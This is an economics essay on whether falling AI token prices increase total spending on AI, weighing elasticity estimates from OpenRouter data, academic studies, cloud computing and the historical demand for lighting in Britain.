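People use the term "Jevons paradox" both for the claim that cheaper AI raises usage and for the claim that it raises spending. Demirer and colleagues use both meanings in one paper, describing the paradox in their introduction as a rise in the quantity demanded but requiring total expenditure to rise in their formal condition. Higher usage is hardly a paradox, since people buy more of most things when the price falls, but spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

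Jevons's own claim is closer to the claim about spending. If an engine needs half as much coal per job, and coal is the main cost, each job costs half as much. Total coal consumption then rises only if the number of jobs more than doubles. In AI, tokens correspond to the jobs and computing to the coal. Phillips grants that Jevons would be "spot on" about token use, but rising token use alone doesn't establish the paradox.

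Phillips attributes part of the fall in token prices to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A price war makes tokens cheaper without reducing the computing each one needs, so customers could use more computing while paying less in total.

### The case that cheaper tokens raise spending

In *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, Rogelberg (June 2026) reported an economist's warning that lower prices were leading companies to spend more. Flight (August 2026) made a fuller case for this view in *Elastic Expectations*, written for the trading firm Citadel Securities. Average token prices had fallen 40% since the end of June, according to Silicon Data. Yet in Ramp's data, AI spending per employee rose in July by 49% at the top 1% of firms, 25% at the top 10% and 9% at the median firm. Flight tentatively concluded that demand was elastic.

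If the price fall caused July's rise in spending, the elasticity would be about 1.8 at the top 1% of firms and 1.2 at the median firm. But the July figures are weak evidence for these estimates. Ramp's first July figure for the top 1% of firms was slightly below its earlier figure for May, so a 49% rise in July would mean that spending had fallen by a third in June. Either these firms cut their spending that much and reversed the cut within a month, or changes in Ramp's sample distorted the comparison. Prices kept falling in August and September, while total token spending stayed flat.

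Flight also pointed to the price of renting AI chips, which had recovered from its June low while token prices kept falling. This is good evidence of demand for computing but weak evidence about customers' spending, because AI companies also need chips for training and for users who pay nothing.

Another difficulty is that customers can lower the average price themselves. Citadel Securities (2026) noted in June that Silicon Data's "LLM Expenditure Index", which despite its name doesn't measure total spending, can fall because users switch to cheaper models. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that agents were also pulling down average prices because so much of their input comes from a cache.

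For example, a firm buys a million tokens for $1, then starts using an agent that adds nine million cached tokens at 10 cents per million. Its token use rises tenfold, its average price per token falls 81% and its bill rises 90%. Someone who mistook the lower average price for a price cut would calculate an elasticity of about 1.4, although the price of each type of token stayed the same.

The effect could be large. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found that agents' share of tokens on OpenRouter grew from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026, while the average price of those tokens fell.

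### Estimates of demand for language models

To measure elasticity properly, researchers need price differences that don't reflect differences in quality. OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, *State of AI* (2026), found that, across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. That almost certainly understates how much buyers respond to price, because the best models are both expensive and popular.

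Demirer and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their December 2025 paper by comparing companies that sell the same open-source model through OpenRouter. Each of their 32,539 observations from 2025 covers one seller, one model and one day. They estimated how the number of tokens sold varied with price, after accounting for each seller's speed, response delay and the length of text it could accept.

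| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.71 to 1.45 |
| Each model's demand on each date, and each seller's usual sales of that model | 1.11 | 0.68 to 1.54 |

The intervals come from the paper's standard errors. The elasticity doubles when the comparison stays within one model, which shows how much differences in quality can distort a simple comparison. The economists prefer the third version. At an elasticity of 1.11, the price fall from $1.15 to $0.68 would raise spending by about 6%, but the interval is wide enough that spending could also fall.

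The estimate covers only open-source models, although most tokens on OpenRouter come from closed ones. It also excludes subscriptions, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, according to Borri and colleagues. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software rather than customers, because the software can choose the seller automatically, partly by price. The economists also could not fully rule out that demand affects prices.

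Cloud computing, an older market with similar customers, gives comparable results. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013. More recent studies estimate average elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5 for renting cloud computers.

### Why switching exaggerates the response

An elasticity estimated from competing sellers' sales includes customers who switch from one seller to another. If two sellers each sell 100 million tokens at $1 per million and one cuts its price by 10%, an elasticity of 1.11 means it sells about 112 million tokens, and its revenue rises from $100 to about $101. Perhaps nine million of the extra tokens come from its rival's customers, and only three million are new demand.

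If the rival then matches the cut, its customers no longer have a reason to leave. Each seller gains only three million tokens of new demand, so together they sell 206 million tokens and take in about $185 instead of $200. The elasticity of demand is above 1 for each seller but about 0.3 for the whole market.

For this reason, Demirer and colleagues interpret an estimate just above 1 as evidence against the paradox in the short run. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, though they did not estimate it.

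A sale by OpenAI shows how large the effect of switching can be. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that OpenAI discounted two models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at its list price. If Luna's discount was 80%, for example, spending on Luna would have nearly tripled. But most of the share OpenAI gained came from other companies' models, so total spending on AI must have risen by much less, if at all.

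MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* summarizes research showing that new models rarely take much demand from rival companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's cheap, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seemed to expand the market instead, according to Demirer and colleagues. A low price can therefore bring in new work as well as win customers from rivals, and the mix varies.

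### How demand can respond over a longer period

Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimate covers only the short run. A firm that doesn't respond to a price cut right away may still build a new product around cheaper tokens a year later.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) divides the response to a lower price into two parts: customers buy more of what AI produces, and developers redesign their products to use more tokens for each piece of work. The elasticities of the two parts add. If a 1% price cut leads Nora to check 0.4% more leases and use 0.8% more tokens on each, the total elasticity is 1.2 and her spending rises. The paper argues that redesign matters more, but its argument is theoretical. Redesign also takes time, so a study of daily price changes would miss most of its effect.

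Firms can also respond by moving to better models or automating tasks that used to be too expensive. The abstract of Demirer and colleagues' 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* gives no elasticity, but passages quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* describe both responses. The median token's score on an index of model intelligence rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

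#### Lighting in Britain

Lighting is a useful historical comparison because economists have long records of its price and use. In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006), Fouquet and Pearson estimated that by 2000 light in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, after adjusting for inflation, and that each person used about 6,500 times as much.

Spending per person therefore roughly doubled over two centuries. But income per person rose 15-fold, so lighting's share of income fell by about six-sevenths. Higher incomes must have caused some of the extra use, so cheaper light alone may not have raised spending at all over the whole period.

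In a 2012 study, Fouquet and Pearson estimated that the price elasticity of demand for light reached 1.7 in the late nineteenth century and then fell rapidly in the twentieth. Cheaper light increased spending while homes and streets were still dark, but raised it much less once people had most of the light they wanted.

AI may be at the earlier stage. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that demand for reasoning has no natural limit as long as more computing gives better results. That seems too strong, because a customer stops paying when a better answer is no longer worth the extra cost, even if the model could keep improving it. But there are many more ways to use a language model than a lamp, so demand for AI could take much longer to level off.

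### How much growth comes from lower prices?

Better models and new users, which raise *A* in the formula, can increase spending without any price cut. On OpenRouter, the average price per token changed little in 2025 while use grew enormously, so a lower average price cannot explain that growth.

However, whether growth in demand counts as a response to lower prices or to new abilities depends partly on how researchers define price. When a better model arrives at the old price, any growth in demand counts as a response to new abilities if they measure the price per token, and as a response to lower prices if they adjust for quality. If they measure the price per completed task, the answer is unclear, because Zhu could not establish whether that price had fallen after adjusting for quality.

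New abilities don't usually seem to raise demand all at once. Demirer and colleagues found that no major release in 2025 except xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 caused an unusual jump in total token use on OpenRouter, which is consistent with gradual adoption. In other passages of the 2026 article that asator quotes in *KI ist anders*, the economists note that a firm can get access to AI with little more than an API key but may need much longer to reorganise its work. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to retrain staff, get regulatory approval and settle who is liable for mistakes. Some of this year's growth may therefore come from decisions firms made a year or more ago.

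OpenRouter's 2026 figures show how much depends on the elasticity. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between early January and mid-November, weekly spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price fell 83%. The formula can divide this growth between lower prices and everything else:

| Assumed elasticity | Growth in tokens from lower prices | Growth in tokens from everything else | Effect of lower prices on spending |
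|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4-fold | 18-fold | –58% |
| 1.11 | 7.0-fold | 6.3-fold | +21% |
| 2 | 34-fold | 1.3-fold | +479% |

At the elasticity Demirer and colleagues prefer, lower prices explain only a small part of the growth in spending. They would explain most of it only if the long-run elasticity were close to 2, which is higher than any of the AI or cloud computing estimates above. Even this calculation treats the whole fall in the average price as a price cut, although some of it must have come from cached tokens and cheaper models.

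EconoTimes also reports an elasticity measure for the same data, which fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. An elasticity of 5.5 would mean that halving the price multiplies use by 45. No plausible response to price is that large, so the measure probably includes growth with other causes.

*Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) gives similar figures for Ramp's customers, whose token use rose 11.1-fold while their spending rose 4.7-fold. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, thinks it is unclear whether demand will grow enough to pay for the data centres.

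The most recent data give less support to the idea that cheaper tokens raise spending. In the four weeks to mid-November, paid token use on OpenRouter was 39% higher than in the previous four weeks, while spending barely changed. This would imply an elasticity of 1 if nothing else had affected demand. But if adoption and better models were still increasing demand, the elasticity must have been lower. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the fall in price would have reduced spending by 15%, and 18% growth in demand from other causes would have offset that.

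Firms also respond differently to lower prices. CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026) reports that large companies tend to keep the savings, while growing companies whose products centre on AI tend to expand their use. A large company with a fixed set of tasks may therefore see its bill fall after a price cut, while a start-up that sells an AI product may see its bill rise because it can afford to serve more customers. The article also notes that OpenRouter's figures leave out free models, subscriptions and calls that customers pay for through their own API accounts.
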